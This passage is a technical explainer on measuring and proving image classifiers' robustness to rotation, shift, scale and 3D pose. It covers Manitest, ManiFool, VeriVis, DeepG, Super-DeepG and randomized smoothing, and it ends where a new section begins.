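Two photographs of the same object usually differ in tilt, position and size at once. A classifier may tolerate each change alone and still fail on the combination. Testing rotation angles alone can't find such a failure, and with several parameters it is also unclear which change is smallest. Kanbak (2017), in *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations*, points out that comparing a rotation of 90° with a shift of 50 pixels is meaningless, because the two numbers measure different things.

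### A common measure for degrees and pixels

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measure every change by its effect on the picture. The simplest such measure is the pixel distance ‖x − x′‖ between the original picture x and the changed picture x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. It is a poor measure of large movements, because once a white shape on a black background has moved clear of its old position, moving or turning it further leaves the distance unchanged. If the shape stays inside the frame, rotations and shifts cannot produce a distance above about 1.41 × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance between the original picture and a completely black one.

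Fawzi and Frossard therefore add up the small changes along the way. Let θ(t) list the angle, shifts and scale at each moment of a gradual movement from the original (t = 0) to the transformed version (t = 1). The length of that path is

length = ∫₀¹ ‖ d/dt T(x, θ(t)) ‖ dt

In practice, a program moves the picture in small steps and adds up the pixel distances between successive images. Many paths lead to the same version, since the program can rotate first and shift afterwards or do both together. The distance d(θ) is the length of the shortest one. The invariance score of an image is the distance to the nearest version with a changed label, divided by ‖x‖:

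Δ(x) = min { d(θ) / ‖x‖ : f(T(x, θ)) ≠ f(x) }

A higher score means the classifier tolerates a larger change. For rotation alone, each degree changes the image by the same amount as long as nothing leaves the frame, so the score is the smallest angle that changes the label, multiplied by a constant for that image. A long, thin 1 has a larger constant than a nearly circular 0, so two digits whose labels change at the same angle can have different scores.

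### Fast marching

To find the nearest label change, Fawzi and Frossard lay a grid over the parameters, with steps of 9° for rotation, half a pixel for shifts and 0.1 for scale. Manitest then searches outwards from the original image by a method called fast marching:

1. Give the original image a distance of 0 and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
2. Among the points not yet settled, choose the one with the smallest distance and settle it.
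3. Run the classifier on the image at that point. If the label differs from the original one, stop and return the distance divided by ‖x‖.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points, keeping the shortest route found so far to each, and return to step 2.

Suppose that rotating a digit by 9° changes it by 0.30, shifting it by half a pixel changes it by 0.12, and the two effects are independent. The exact distance to the point that combines them is √(0.30² + 0.12²), or 0.32. A route along the grid lines has a length of 0.42. Fast marching also allows routes that cut between grid points, which gives an estimate of 0.37, and a finer grid would bring that estimate closer to the exact value. If the label changes at the combined point, the search stops there, long before it reaches a pure rotation of 27° at a distance of 0.90.

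The search settles points in order of increasing distance, so the first label change it finds is the nearest one on the grid. Unlike bisection, it doesn't require the classifier to keep failing after its first failure, but it can skip a narrow band of failures between grid points, as a coarse sweep can. The distances are approximate because fast marching is only guaranteed to converge to the true distance when a small change in any direction alters the image about equally, and real images don't meet that condition. Fawzi and Frossard nevertheless found the estimates accurate when the steps were small enough.

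### Scores on digits and small photographs

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST. Two are support vector machines, a linear one with a flat boundary between classes and another with a curved boundary. The third is a small convolutional network with two hidden layers. The fourth uses a scattering transform, a fixed set of filters designed so that slight deformations of the image barely change the output.

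| Classifier | Test error | Score, shifts | Score, scale and rotation | Score, all combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Curved support vector machine | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering transform | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The last two classifiers have nearly the same error, but the scattering transform tolerates shifts noticeably better. Every classifier scores lowest when rotation, shift and scale can be combined, because allowing more kinds of change can never make the smallest label-altering change larger.

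Training on distorted copies of the digits raised the combined score of the support vector machine with a curved decision boundary by around 50%. This put it above the convolutional network trained without such copies and level with the scattering transform. The copies combined shifts of up to 3 pixels, scales from 0.7 to 1.3 and rotations of up to about 11°. The scattering transform is designed to tolerate movement, whereas the support vector machine had to learn that tolerance from examples.

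Fawzi and Frossard trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The error fell from 35.6% to 25.0% and then to 22.7%. The invariance scores rose with each added layer, and the third layer raised them strongly even though it improved accuracy only a little.

Scores were generally much lower than on MNIST. Part of that gap may come from dividing by ‖x‖, because a bright, even background increases ‖x‖ but adds little to the path length. The pictures are more convincing evidence of fragility, because Fawzi and Frossard could hardly see any difference between the original and the version that changed the three-layer network's answer for images with an average score or less.

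### Stepping towards the decision boundary

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. In an illustration by Kanbak, fast marching needs at least 3 steps to reach a certain point with one parameter, 9 with two and 27 with three. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, therefore replace the grid with a method called ManiFool, which follows the gradient towards the nearest decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes:

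1. Choose a rival class and compute g, the lead of the current class over it in raw score.
2. Compute the gradient ∇g, which shows how each pixel affects that lead.
3. Find the mixture of rotation, shift and scale whose effect on the pixels comes closest to the change that would reduce the lead fastest.
4. Choose the step length that reduces the lead most, add part of the previous step as momentum, and transform the image.
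5. Repeat until the label changes or the search reaches its limit on steps.
6. Do the same for the other most probable rivals and keep the smallest transformation.

The third step is necessary because the gradient may call for darkening a few scattered pixels, which no rotation can do. Let J be a table with one column per parameter, showing how every pixel changes when that parameter rises slightly. The direction of movement is then

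u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ ∇g

This is the ordinary least-squares formula, with one entry in u for each parameter.

ManiFool also measures distance with less computation. It assumes that the direct path to the transformed image is the shortest and adds up the pixel distances along it. Kanbak checked this against fast marching, using three random shifts of each of 200 digits. The direct measure was 0.11 lower on average, where the mean distance was 2.52, but the two measures had a correlation of 0.9988. The direct measure is therefore accurate enough for ranking shifts, though the check did not cover rotation or scale.

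The next comparison uses 1,000 MNIST digits and a small convolutional network. A lower score is better because it means the search found a smaller combined change that alters the label.

| Allowed changes | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shift | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scale and shift | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
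| Rotation, scale and shift | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

When rotation, shift and scale were all allowed, ManiFool's transformations were less than 1% longer on average and took about a tenth of the time to find. When only shifts were allowed, they were 9% longer and took practically the same time.

### Depth and further training

Kanbak and colleagues then ran ManiFool on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks had higher invariance scores. Between families, neither depth nor the number of parameters reliably predicted which network would score higher. ResNet-18 scored lower than VGG-16 despite being deeper, and VGG-16 scored lower than ResNet-50 despite having more parameters.

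They also applied random transformations of a fixed distance and counted how many changed the label. Deeper networks did better on this test too, although this time ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 beat the VGG networks. The test doesn't use gradients, so deeper networks can't have looked more robust only because ManiFool searched them less successfully.

In another experiment, they gave a ResNet-18 extra training on CIFAR-10. After one more pass through the data, its scores for affine transformations (which add stretching and slanting to rotation, shift and scale) were as follows:

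| Images in the extra pass | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| No extra pass | 1.13 |
| Original images | 1.10 |
| Randomly transformed images | 1.55 |
| Transformed images found by ManiFool | 1.78 |

The last score may overstate the gain, because the same search produced both the training images and the test. A network could learn to make the search fail without becoming more robust to the transformations themselves. But the network trained on ManiFool's images also changed its label considerably less often under random transformations, so at least part of the gain is real. Its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.6%.

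### Could a closer failure go unnoticed?

Engstrom and colleagues object that nobody knows how close ManiFool's results are to those of an exhaustive search. The objection is reasonable, because their own gradient search missed many failures that a grid search found. They also say that ManiFool's extra training seems to work less well than their worst-of-10 training, which they attribute to the same difficulty with gradients.

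In Kanbak's thesis, an early version of ManiFool, without momentum, changed the label of only 60.7% of digits when it could use shifts alone, because it got stuck where every small step increased the original label's lead. It succeeded on 96% when rotation and scale were added, and on 99.2% with the eight parameters of a full change of perspective. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' suspicion that a gradient search gets trapped because it has few parameters to vary. When rotation, shift and scale were all available, the early version's transformations were also about 25% longer than Manitest's, even though the comparison left out the digits on which ManiFool failed.

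The published version comes much closer to Manitest, but that comparison uses digits, where the loss has fewer local peaks than on photographs. It also reports averages, which can hide large errors on single images. Manitest can also miss a label change between grid points, and Kanbak reports cases in which ManiFool found a closer one for that reason. A ManiFool score is therefore best read as an upper limit on the distance to the nearest label change. On ImageNet, nobody has shown how far below that limit the true distance lies.

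They also complain that the distance is harder to interpret than an angle. An engineer who installs cameras can use a limit of 5° but not an invariance score of 1.5. A tester can easily fix this by reporting the transformation's angle, shift and scale along with its score. But limits on each parameter treat a 30° rotation with the largest shift as no worse than a 1° rotation, so they show whether a failure exists within the limits but not which failure is the smallest.

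### The price of trying everything

Engstrom and colleagues could search every point on their grid because they had three parameters and tried only five values for each shift. With 31 values for every parameter, a grid over rotation, two shifts and scale has 923,521 points per image, and one over the six parameters of an affine transformation has about 888 million. For combinations of this size, testers can often run only methods that might miss the smallest change that alters the label.

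*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a search tool that needs neither gradients nor a full grid. It treats the permitted ranges as a box and tests the centre. It then divides the box into thirds, tests the new centres, and keeps dividing the parts where the true class has a small lead or where a large region remains unexplored. On a ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs, it took an average of 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 with four. For rotations of up to 20° combined with shifts and scaling, GeoRobust and a grid search each left 46% of images correctly classified, while random sampling left 49%. The number of steps needed for a given precision can still grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

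GeoRobust looks for the worst change within fixed limits, but a tester could use it to find the smallest change that causes a failure by shrinking all the limits together. Bisection would work because any failure within one set of limits also lies within every wider set. The answer would be only as reliable as GeoRobust's search within each set, and the tester would have to decide how many pixels of shift count as much as one degree of rotation.

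Wang and colleagues also tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, and their results complicate the finding about depth. Under the worst combination that GeoRobust found, accuracy was 10.6% for ResNet-34 and 54.0% for ResNet-50, but it was about the same for the versions with 101 and 152 layers, at 54.2% and 53.8%. ResNet-34 was also 14 percentage points less accurate on undistorted images, so depth may not fully explain its low accuracy on distorted ones.

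These searches can report only the failures they find. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) instead aim to prove, in *Certified geometric robustness*, that small rotations, shifts and changes of scale cause no failures.

### A changed label is not always an error

Manitest and ManiFool compare the new label with the classifier's original label, not the true one, so a change is sure to be an error only if the original label was right. If a network mistakes a truck for a car, the smallest transformation that changes the label may correct the mistake, and a high invariance score only means that the mistake is stable.

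Images that a network misclassifies before any transformation affect its average score. In Kanbak's thesis, the ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers misclassified 30%, 27% and 24% of ImageNet validation images, so in a typical random sample, almost a third of the images behind ResNet-18's score would start with a wrong label. A wrong label's score also tends to exceed the other labels' scores by less, so a smaller transformation is usually enough to change the label. A less accurate network may get a lower invariance score partly for that reason, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of depth. To measure the smallest change that causes an error, a tester should score only the images the network initially classifies correctly and separately report the share it misclassifies.

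## Proving that an image survives every angle in a range

A sweep leaves untested angles at which the classifier could fail, no matter how small the steps are. A tester can prove that the classifier gets an image right throughout a range only by showing either that the range contains few enough different pictures to test them all, or that the model's scores cannot change enough between one tested angle and the next to cause an error.

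### Angles at which the picture changes

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, enumerate the distinct images that a range of rotations can produce. Their system, VeriVis, assumes nearest-neighbour interpolation, so each pixel of the rotated image copies a single pixel of the original. As the angle grows, the position each pixel copies from moves along a circle. The copied value can change only at a critical angle, where that position crosses a line halfway between two rows or columns of pixels. The image stays the same between neighbouring critical angles, so one test covers every angle between them.

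A grid of 3 × 3 pixels is small enough to work through by hand. With the middle pixel at (0, 0), the side pixel at (1, 0) moves to (cos θ, sin θ). It crosses the line y = 0.5 at 30° and the line x = 0.5 at 60°. The corner pixel at (1, 1) is farther from the centre and crosses its lines at 24.3° and 65.7°. The other pixels cross at the same angles by symmetry, so a quarter turn produces only five different pictures:

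| Rotation | Each corner copies | Each side pixel copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 24.3° | itself | itself |
| 24.3° to 30° | a neighbouring side pixel | itself |
| 30° to 60° | a neighbouring side pixel | a neighbouring corner |
| 60° to 65.7° | a neighbouring side pixel | the next side pixel |
| 65.7° to 90° | the next corner | the next side pixel |

Tests at 12°, 27°, 45°, 63° and 78° cover the whole quarter turn. A sweep in 18° steps takes six tests but misses two of the five pictures.

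In general, if a pixel starts at (i, j) and crosses a halfway line at (i′, j′), the critical angle is

θ = arccos( (i·i′ + j·j′) / (√(i² + j²) × √(i′² + j′²)) )

For the side pixel, (i′, j′) is (0.866, 0.5), which gives 30°. (The paper prints the numerator as ij + i′j′, apparently a misprint, since that would give 64°.)

Pei and colleagues show that the number of critical angles grows at most with the square of the number of pixels. Their maximum counts for rotations of up to 2° in either direction grow more slowly than that:

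| Image size in pixels | Critical angles from −2° to 2° |
|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 8,370 |
| 224 × 224 | 95,496 |
| 299 × 299 | 225,552 |

The counts are close to 0.0085 times the cube of the image's side, because doubling the side gives four times as many pixels and each travels twice as far. By the same rule, a range of 30° either way takes about 2,800 runs for a 28-pixel handwritten digit and about 1.4 million for a 224-pixel photograph. The method is therefore practical over a wide range for digits but only over a narrow one for photographs. VeriVis took about 12 minutes per image to cover 2° either way with VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier.

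### What VeriVis found

VeriVis needs only a model's outputs, so Pei and colleagues could test six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services and four networks that steer a car. They used twelve kinds of change, including blur, brightness and rotation. They did not test rotation on the commercial services, where each query cost $0.001. At that price, checking one 224-pixel image for rotations up to 2° either way would cost about $95, and Google's service would take about a day to process the queries.

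For the six classifiers, they counted the critical angles at which the predicted class changed, averaged over ten photographs:

| Classifier | Angles with a changed class | Share of the maximum count |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8,783 | 9% |
| VGG-19 | 25,308 | 27% |
| MobileNet | 11,459 | 12% |
| ResNet-50 | 9,758 | 10% |
| Xception | 10,604 | 5% |
| Inception-v3 | 45,643 | 20% |

These shares are surprisingly high for rotations a person would hardly notice. But with only ten photographs, one or two images that a network classifies by a narrow margin could account for much of an average. Like Manitest and ManiFool, VeriVis counts any change from the model's original answer, so some of the changes may correct wrong answers.

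The abstract reports that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average, but that figure does not include rotation. It is the average of four results for MobileNet on 100,000 photographs:

- 28.5% for median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood
- 34.6% for erosion, which spreads dark areas
- 31.0% for dilation, which spreads bright areas
- 32.8% for reflection

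None of these needed more than four tests per image. MobileNet's accuracy on unaltered images was 70.7%, so for each kind of change, it must have misclassified most of the images it had originally got right under at least one of a few simple alterations.

Testing every distinct picture also finds violations that a faster search misses. For changes in brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based search. The brightness levels that caused them formed no obvious pattern, whereas average smoothing tended to cause violations at every kernel size above a threshold. Bisection would therefore be much safer for smoothing than for brightness.

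### Baidu's Perceptron

Perceptron, an open-source toolkit from Baidu (2019), includes a function called RotationMetric that applies the same idea. In its verification mode, it works as follows:

1. List the critical angles in the range, using the image's height and width.
2. Take the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring critical angles.
3. Rotate the image to each midpoint and run the model, moving outward from 0°, first in one direction and then in the other.
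4. Stop at the first error in each direction and record the last angle that passed.

This mode is off by default. Without it, the function runs a linear search over 1,000 evenly spaced angles, half in each direction. If the tester sets no range, the search goes up to 180° either way in steps of 0.36°. In both modes, the function saves the last passing angle as "verifiable_bounds", although the ordinary search doesn't check the angles between its steps. If the tester turns off early stopping, the ordinary search continues past an error, so the saved angle can lie beyond that error.

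The verification mode has a problem of its own. It rotates images with warpAffine, a function from the OpenCV image library, and does not choose an interpolation method. The default for warpAffine is bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. On the 3 × 3 grid, a side pixel then keeps 81% of its own value at 10° and 79% at 11°, although there is no critical angle between them. One test no longer covers the whole interval. (A computer stores pixel values with limited precision, so the number of different pictures is still finite, but it is far larger than the number of critical angles.)

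Baidu's code also uses two different centres. It calculates the critical angles around the true centre of the pixel grid, but rotates the image around a point half a pixel to the right and half a pixel down. A quarter turn around that point pushes one row of pixels out of the frame. Even with copied pixels, the picture would not change at exactly the calculated angles.

The tests on a 224-pixel image are about 0.00004° apart, so an error between them is very unlikely, but the tests don't prove that there is none. For a proof, a tester would have to select nearest-neighbour interpolation and use the same centre in both calculations. VeriVis also transforms images with OpenCV, so its guarantee for rotation depends on the same choice of interpolation.

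### Bounding every pixel

If pixels blend, a tester can instead calculate limits on how much each one changes. In 2019, Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this with a system called DeepG. It divides the range of angles into intervals and finds two straight lines for each pixel in each interval, one that stays below the pixel's value and one that stays above it:

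1. Rotate the image by several angles in the interval and fit a line below the sampled values and another above them.
2. Calculate the most by which the pixel's value could cross either line between the samples.
3. Move each line outward by that amount.

The second step relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. If a pixel's brightness is 0.60 at 10° and cannot change by more than 0.05 per degree, it must stay between 0.55 and 0.65 at every angle from 9° to 11°, including the untested ones.

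The paper works through an example of one pixel in a handwritten digit as the rotation angle φ goes from 0 to 0.785 radians (45°). At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line 1.07 − 0.90φ is at or below all five samples, but at φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is above the maximum possible brightness of 1. DeepG calculates that the line is too high by at most 0.08, adds 0.02 for the calculation's tolerance, and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ. The new line is below the pixel's true brightness at every angle in the interval.

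A second program, called a verifier, then carries these limits through the network layer by layer. It ends with a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. The proof succeeds if

lowest score of the true class > highest score of every other class

Suppose the true class scores between 4 and 7 across an interval of angles, and its closest rival scores between 1 and 3.5. Then no angle in the interval can cause an error. If the rival's upper limit is 4.5 instead, the proof fails, even if the true class scores 6 at the only angle where the rival reaches 4.5. The limits also cover combinations of pixel values that no rotation produces, so a failed proof doesn't mean the classifier makes an error.

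Balunović and colleagues tested DeepG on images that their networks classified correctly when upright. DeepG proved 87.8% of the MNIST digits safe for rotations of up to 30° either way, compared with 7.1% for an earlier method that gives each pixel a fixed minimum and maximum. For CIFAR-10 images and rotations of up to 10°, the figures were 87.8% and 28.4%.

They also rotated each image by 100 random angles and found errors in 10.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. The percentages fit a sample of 74 images, of which DeepG proved 65, random rotation caused errors in 8, and one remained undecided. For the digits, random rotation found no errors, so the 12.2% that DeepG could not prove remained undecided.

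How a network is trained strongly affects how much a tester can prove about it. In an MNIST experiment with shifts of up to 2 pixels, a network with standard training made errors on 52% of images under random shifts, and DeepG proved that 12% would survive every shift in the range. Training on shifted digits cut the errors to 4% and raised the proved share to 46.5%. Adding adversarial training against small pixel changes raised the proved share to 77%, while errors fell only to 1%. Loose limits on pixel values act much like noise, so a network that tolerates noise is easier to prove safe. A network with a low proved share may therefore be hard to analyse rather than prone to errors.

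### Adding noise to the classifier

*TSS* avoids analysing the network's layers by changing the classifier. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the class that comes out most likely overall. This is randomised smoothing. It makes the answer less sensitive to small changes in the pixels, and the amount of protection follows from the probabilities. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A, every other class has at most p_B, and σ is the strength of the noise, the answer cannot change as long as the pixel distance from the tested image is below

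R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

A 30° rotation changes the pixels by far more than R. *TSS* therefore tests many closely spaced angles and calculates M, the largest pixel distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest tested picture. If M is smaller than the R of every tested picture, and the smoothed classifier classifies all of them correctly, it is also correct at every other angle in the range.

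*TSS* calculates M by placing a second, finer set of angles between the tested ones and using a Lipschitz constant to cover the angles still left between them. The network has to run only on the tested angles, which saves computation because each one can take 10,000 noisy copies, although the program stops early when fewer are enough.

Blur is simpler than rotation because blurring a picture twice is equivalent to blurring it once by a larger amount. *TSS* uses random blurs instead of random noise and directly calculates a limit on the extra blur that the smoothed classifier tolerates. Rotations do not combine this way, because two turns of 15° blend the pixels twice and give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30°.

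The next table gives rotation results for 500 images from each dataset. The attacks search for an angle that causes an error, so the share of images that survive them is an upper limit on the share that are safe at every angle in the range.

| Dataset | Range either way | Proved correct | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50° | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° | 63.6% | 69.4% |
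| ImageNet | 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% |

For the smoothed ImageNet classifier, the true share of images that are safe throughout the range lies between 30.4% and 37.8%. Its accuracy on upright photographs was only 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network of the same design. The ordinary network also resisted the attacks on 37.0% of images, so on ImageNet smoothing provided a guarantee but hardly any extra resistance to the rotations tried.

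The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times per image. It is also based on random samples and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even this error rate rules the method out where security depends on an absolute guarantee. For someone studying one photograph, the 0.1% matters much less than whether a digital rotation resembles the effect of tilting a camera.

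### Faster and tighter proofs

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) trades precision for speed by using a fixed minimum and maximum for each pixel. These limits are loose, so it tightens them by dividing the range into a very large number of small intervals. It also trains networks to suit this kind of proof.

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, keeps DeepG's sloping lines but calculates them with direct formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. It produced some of the strongest results of 2026. DeepG's own MNIST network classified 98 of 100 upright digits correctly, and Super-DeepG proved that it still classifies all 98 correctly at every rotation of up to 30°. This took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG with intervals of the same width.

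On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG proved that 65 of 100 images stay correctly classified under every rotation of up to 10°. DeepG proved the same number but took about 40 minutes per image, compared with 1.9 seconds for Super-DeepG. The 2022 method proved only 23% on this network, even with intervals of 0.000002°. On networks trained for the 2022 method, it did as well as Super-DeepG, and on MNIST it was much faster.

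Larger images are still difficult to verify. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Super-DeepG proved that a network with no special training for rotation would classify 18 of 100 images correctly at every rotation of up to 5°. The 2022 method ran out of memory before matching that result.

DeepG's 87.8% on CIFAR-10 is a percentage of only the images that the network classified correctly at the start. As a percentage of all 100 images, it is 65%, which is the fairer comparison with the 70.6% of *TSS*. With samples of this size and different networks, a gap of five or six points is weak evidence about which method is better. *TSS* has the widest range on large photographs, while DeepG and Super-DeepG prove their results with certainty for an ordinary classifier.

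*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends pixel bounds from flat rotation to camera movement. The method covers flat objects, such as traffic signs and road markings, whose appearance from a new position can be calculated with a formula. The formula divides by a quantity that depends on the viewing angle, and the pixel bounds fail if that quantity reaches zero, so the method has to check for this. The formula also holds for scenes that are not flat if the camera turns without changing position. Durand and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible and found that camera movement could make the classifier fail.

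### A proved angle is a lower bound

All these works fix a range and count the images that pass. For a single image, a tester can instead start at 0° and prove one small interval after another until a proof fails. The angle reached this way, θ_proved, cannot be larger than the breaking point. The smallest angle at which any test finds an error, θ_error, cannot be smaller than it. Together they enclose it:

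θ_proved ≤ θ₊(x) ≤ θ_error

The classifier gets the invented image from the truck section wrong from 21° to 24° and again from 45° to 60°. Proofs that each cover 1° might succeed up to 19° and fail from 19° to 20°, although the classifier is right at every angle in that interval. A sweep finds an error at 21°, so the proofs and the sweep together place the breaking point between 19° and 21°.

The proof tends to stop short of the breaking point because the true class's lead shrinks to zero as the angle approaches it. Near that point, even slightly loose limits are enough to make the proof fail. Narrower intervals tighten the limits and bring the proved angle closer to the breaking point, but they take more computation, and an interval that contains an error still cannot pass.

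In the MNIST tests by Cohen and colleagues, Super-DeepG proved 86 digits safe using 6° intervals and 98 using 1° intervals, with the same network and the same range. The twelve additional digits were already safe, but the method could not prove it with the wider intervals. A tester who took the first result as a measure of robustness would have counted them as failures.

Proofs are also useful beyond the breaking point. In the invented example, a tester could try to prove that the classifier is correct throughout each interval between 25° and 44°, where it has recovered. Each successful proof rules out a hidden band of errors in that interval. The tester can then mark every interval in the whole range as proved safe, containing a known error, or undecided, and use further computation on the undecided ones.

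## Rendered objects turned in three dimensions

Rotating a flat photograph only moves pixels that are already in it, so a program can calculate every rotated picture and a proof can cover them all. Turning the object itself can hide some parts and reveal others, as when a mug's handle disappears behind it and a printed logo comes into view. No formula can calculate the new picture from the original photograph, because the logo isn't in it. A tester needs photographs taken from many sides, or a three-dimensional model of the object and a program that renders pictures of it.

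The change can be large. A bus 10 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, seen from far away and side-on, appears 10 metres wide. After it turns by an angle θ, its apparent width is

width = 10 × |cos θ| + 2.5 × |sin θ|

where the first part is the side and the second is the front. The front takes up 8% of the width at 20°, 30% at 60° and all of it at 90°, when the side has vanished.

Testers describe such turns by three angles. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and roll tilts it sideways. When the object faces the camera, roll looks the same as rotating a flat image. The renderer moves each corner point v of the model to

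v′ = R_yaw × R_pitch × R_roll × v + t

where each R is a rotation matrix and t is a shift, and then draws whatever surfaces face the camera and have nothing in front of them.

### Which turns cause the most errors

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared how different kinds of rotation affect 38 ImageNet classifiers, using renderings of 17 objects, including a tank, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. All 38 were less accurate when the object was more than 10° from upright, by between 14.5 and 45.5 percentage points.

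Most networks did slightly worse when the object turned out of the image plane than when it turned within the plane. The best network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, whose training included rotated images, did very well when the whole image rotated but less well when only the object did. Training on rotated images therefore does not fully prepare a network for rotated objects.

The background also affected the results. Weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a rotated object, while the best networks did better when it rotated with the object. A plain background removes this complication.

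Every network's accuracy under out-of-plane rotation was lowest at 90° and higher at larger angles, so the networks must have classified some objects correctly again after failing at 90°. Bisection assumes that a network that fails at one angle also fails at every larger angle, so it is unreliable over a half turn.

Abbas and Deny also combined rotation about all three axes with changes of size. For most networks, a simple product predicted the accuracy well:

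accuracy with both changes ≈ accuracy when rotated × accuracy when rescaled

If rotation and rescaling cause errors independently, a network that is right 80% of the time after rotation and 70% of the time after rescaling would be right about 56% of the time after both (0.8 × 0.7).

Videos of real objects were easier to classify. On about 10,000 frames filmed by people walking around everyday things, accuracy was on average only 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes. People who walk around a chair seldom film it from below, so the videos probably contain few of the hardest views.

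### The item-response curve

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how responses change as an experimenter varies a stimulus by controlled amounts. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, applied its methods to five ImageNet classifiers, among them AlexNet and VGG-16. The result for each is an item-response curve, which plots accuracy against distortion level:

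1. For each class, find the model's preferred view, the picture it classifies correctly with the highest certainty. For each of 40 rendered objects, the search covered 100,000 random combinations of rotation and size.
2. Distort that view at up to 200 levels, spaced closely near the preferred view and more widely farther away.
3. Score each response between −1 and 1. The size of the score is the model's certainty, and its sign is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong.
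4. At each level, plot the share of classes with a positive score.
5. Smooth the curve by averaging over a sliding window of 15 points.

The invented 7 from the first section would score 0.99, 0.80, −0.55 and −0.91 at its four angles. The fourth step uses only the sign of each score, so the uncertain error (−0.55) and the more certain one (−0.91) count equally in the curve. Certainty affects the curve only through the choice of preferred view.

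Each model starts from its own preferred view, so a 20° turn may produce different pictures for AlexNet and VGG-16. Distortion from this view should only lower a model's score or leave it unchanged, although for rendered objects the search finds the view only approximately. Starting from the preferred view favours the models, as does using photographs from their training set.

The levels are spaced logarithmically, so each is a fixed percentage larger than the last. With 200 levels from 0.1° to 180°, for example, the increase is 3.8%. The steps are about 0.04° near 1° but more than 6° near 180°, and 123 of the 200 levels lie below 10°. This spacing locates a failure at a small angle precisely but can miss a narrow band of errors at large angles.

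### What the curves looked like

For some 3D rotations, accuracy at choosing among 1,000 classes fell below about 20%. The same rotations lowered accuracy much less in an easier test, which involved comparing a network's internal features for the turned object with those for two other pictures and picking the better match. Guessing is right 50% of the time in the easier test, compared with 0.1% in the first. Even so, the result suggests that features can still identify a turned object when the network mislabels it.

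The networks quickly became less accurate as contrast rose, but lowering it did little harm until the objects were very faint. This is probably because strong contrast turns many pixels pure black or white and erases the detail between them, whereas weak contrast keeps the pattern but makes it fainter. Real night-time photographs also have noise, glare and blur, so these results don't justify RichardWebster and colleagues' inference that self-driving cars should see well in the dark.

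All five networks followed the same trends, which the paper attributes to their shared training data. The experiment cannot establish this, because it did not vary the data and all five networks are convolutional.

They also tested 24 people (21 for contrast). Each person saw a picture for 50 milliseconds and had unlimited time to answer. People and models performed similarly in only two of the eleven experiments. People did better in most of the others, but worse when contrast was lowered or brightness was raised.

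This comparison is too small to find the human limit. Each person completed five trials per distortion, all at one fixed level, so the results don't show how performance changes as the distortion increases. In the classification task, people chose among three classes, while the models chose among 1,000. The pictures also showed VGG-16's preferred views, and people might have found other views easier.

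### Each point is an average

Each point on the curve combines results for one picture per class, which means 1,000 photographs or 40 rendered objects. At 20% accuracy, the model classifies eight of the 40 objects correctly, but the curve does not show which eight. If accuracy is 50% at both 30° and 60°, the model may be right on the same 20 objects at both angles, or it may get those 20 wrong at 60° and the other 20 right.

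Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues (2018), in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics*, recommend item-response curves because they summarise a model's errors example by example and pinpoint the conditions that cause failure. The individual scores provide this detail, but the plotted curve doesn't show which object each score belongs to. Smoothing hides more detail. If accuracy dropped from 100% to zero at one level and recovered at the next, the smoothed curve would fall only to 93%. A tester who wants each object's breaking point has to save the individual scores before pooling them.

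### From a curve to one number

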